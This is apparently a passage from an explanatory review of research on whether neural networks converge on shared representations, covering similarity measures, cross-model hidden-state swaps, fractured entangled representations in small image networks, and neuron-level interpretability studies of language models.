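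In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once, because mKNN is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they connected all the inputs with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every input. They measured the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. In the example with five pictures, both trees link A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, so the overlap is 1.

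They also made versions of both measures that give each shared link or neighbour a weight of

exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)|/τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its distances in the two networks, after rescaling, and τ is now a tolerance. With τ = 1, a distance that is twice as large in one network as in the other gets a weight of 0.5. With τ = 0.01, a difference of just 1% reduces the weight to 0.37.

After calibration, agreement about neighbours and tree links generally rose with capability. As the tolerance shrank, both kinds of agreement weakened and the upward trend flattened. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and across the whole collection, but much less on how far apart the inputs are.

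The evidence for the global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. Some of the overlap between trees must therefore come from the agreement that mKNN already measures. The strictest tolerance, 0.0001, is also so small that hardly any two separately trained networks could meet it.

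Language models seem to agree more closely with each other than with vision models. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave one model the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its hidden state at "Germany" with another model's hidden state at "France", after rotating the replacement and multiplying it by a single number. Across 12 models from eight families, such swaps produced the new answer (here, "Paris") at a median rate of 41%, compared with 55% when the replacement came from the same model. Transformations more flexible than rotation and scaling rarely worked better.

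Rotation and rescaling preserve relative distances, so this result fits the original Platonic hypothesis better than the weaker versions. It doesn't contradict the other studies, because Cheng and colleagues compared models of one kind on simple facts, and a swapped hidden state can change an answer without being an exact match. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found another sign of shared structure. They learned to translate between the lists of numbers that different models use to represent passages of text, without having any passage represented by both models.

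### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may agree because their data contain the same errors. Even in Huh and colleagues' idealised proof, networks converge on representing which things occur together, whatever the reason. If rulers and malignant lesions have a PMI of 0.41 in a clinic's photographs, they have the same PMI in notes that fully describe those photographs. An image network and a text network would then both represent the two as related, and both could fail at a clinic that measures every lesion. Similarly, all 20 pathology models in the comparison described earlier encoded which hospital an image came from.

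*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a philosophical version of this argument. Without a criterion for what a hidden state is about, researchers testing the hypothesis risk mistaking a spurious correlation for a representation of reality. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that networks may also converge because researchers favour designs that imitate human reasoning and run well on existing hardware.

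How similar two networks appear also depends on the inputs used to compare them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a hidden state depends on the input as well as on the network, so the models alone are unlikely to explain their agreement. For example, most vision models would probably look more alike when compared on images of dogs and lorries than on images of similar dog breeds.

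The training objective can also increase agreement between networks without making them more capable. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study joint-embedding predictive architectures, such as LeJEPA. They prove that two such networks, one trained on images and one on text, learn the same representation up to a rotation if each training pair consists of two observations of one scene. Next-token prediction instead relates parts of a single document, and they argue that this is why language models' representations come to match those of vision models only with scale. Their 109-million-weight text network matched vision models better than any language model they tested, including one with 72 billion weights.

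According to *플라토닉 표현 정리* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper, the small network scored 0.184 on Huh and colleagues' benchmark and the large one 0.154. However, a captioning system built on an existing vision model wrote most of the small network's training text, so some of the agreement may have come from that vision model. The summary adds that the proof assumes a finite world and perfect training, and that one of its conditions remains unproved for the objective used in the experiments.

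Agreement with a system that learned from different data is better evidence. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) broke down object similarities in 162 vision models into a small number of dimensions, then counted how often each dimension recurred across models. The recurring dimensions were easier to interpret and more closely related to the meaning of an image. Models with more of them also better predicted human similarity judgements and activity in macaque visual cortex. Differences in architecture, objective, training data and size didn't explain why some dimensions recurred. A quirk of one dataset is therefore unlikely to explain the agreement, although the human and macaque visual systems can also share biases.

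### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that better performance necessarily means a better representation. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce a fractured entangled representation, in which the network stores one concept as several disconnected pieces (fractured) that interfere with unrelated concepts (entangled).

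A symmetrical curve can illustrate fracture. The function w·|x| is the same on both sides of zero for any weight w. The function

w₁·ReLU(x) + w₂·ReLU(−x)

gives the same curve when both weights are 1, but only because they happen to be equal. Changing w₁ alone changes one side and breaks the symmetry. A network that has learned the second function produces the correct output without representing the symmetry in one place.

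Kumar and colleagues looked for this in small networks that each draw one image. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The image's pixels are the only inputs, so a picture of a neuron's activation at every pixel shows everything the neuron does.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked from 15 at a time. The software then mutated the weights and structure of the networks behind the chosen images. One line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the network that drew it in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same layers, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, producing an image that looks identical to the first.

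Pictures of individual neurons look very different in the two networks. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons show a patchwork of irregular patterns, many with fine detail that doesn't resemble a skull. Symmetry is absent for 12 layers and appears only in the output.

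Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, and most changes left a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the image and almost always broke its symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues checked several reasons why the trained network might only seem disordered. Pictures of single neurons would miss orderly features that lay along combinations of neurons, so they also looked at the principal components of the hidden states and changed the weights in random directions. Both checks still showed disorder. Networks built only from ReLU units gave similar results. They chose which weight changes to show in the paper, but they published the full set and describe their selection as broadly representative.

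A more serious objection is that these networks are tiny and were trained on only one image. The training does not reward a general concept of a face, because the network never has to draw another face. Huh and colleagues predict convergence among networks that solve many tasks, so two networks that solve a single task in different ways are not a counterexample.

The evolved network was also unusual in that it descended from networks that had drawn many other images, and visitors had chosen among their variants. Lineages whose mutations produced coherent new images probably gave visitors more to choose from, so the breeding may have selected for the same orderly response to weight changes that the experiment later measured. The network trained by gradient descent was under no such selection and was trained only to reproduce the finished skull. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether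 the optimiser, the fixed objective or the lack of earlier images caused its disorder. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that all training by gradient descent produces such disorder.

Kumar and colleagues give GPT-3, from 2020, as one example among language models. It correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in all three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals in all three trials of that question. This suggests that its addition depended on what it was adding, though this is a very small test of an old model. Kumar and colleagues accept that such errors become harder to find as models grow, but reply that the fracture could persist, since it can't be seen in the trained network's flawless image of a skull either.

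Their hypothesis therefore needs evidence from inside large networks. Gradient descent produces orderly representations under some conditions. For example, transformers learned to represent five parallel processes in nearly perpendicular subspaces of the hidden state.

### What individual neurons do

Many researchers had thought that language models were entangled at the level of single neurons. Neurons often responded to several unrelated things, and the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts together. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that such entanglement is much less common than they thought.

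Nick Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, re-examined InceptionV1, an image network that had supplied the best-known examples. When Cammarata first studied it, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

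According to Cammarata, many of a neuron's seemingly unrelated jobs develop from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, supports the main claim with experiments on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons' functions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, though this was a fairly easy test because the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons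 that each had unrelated functions.

That model may be unusually sparse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep when all were allowed the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold, which gives researchers many more to follow in larger models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody has shown whether the methods work on companies' closed models.

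Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the hidden state. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that adding neurons' vectors to the hidden state steered models about as well as trained methods did.

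These findings count against widespread entanglement within single neurons, but they don't rule out fracture. A model could have one set of clean neurons for adding pencils and another for adding chickens. Cammarata found that when an image network had more neurons, it had many neurons for particular cars instead of a single car neuron. Those neurons could capture useful detail, or the network could be storing what all cars have in common many times over. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented related concepts, but they could be either duplicates or parts of a single mechanism.

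A neuron that responds to only one thing does not necessarily represent anything useful. For example, a neuron in a skin classifier that responded only to rulers would be easy to interpret, but it would not represent anything about the skin.

Kumar and colleagues' weight changes suggest a more direct test for fracture. Researchers could find the neurons a language model uses to add up pencils, alter them, and check whether its sums about chickens change in the same way.
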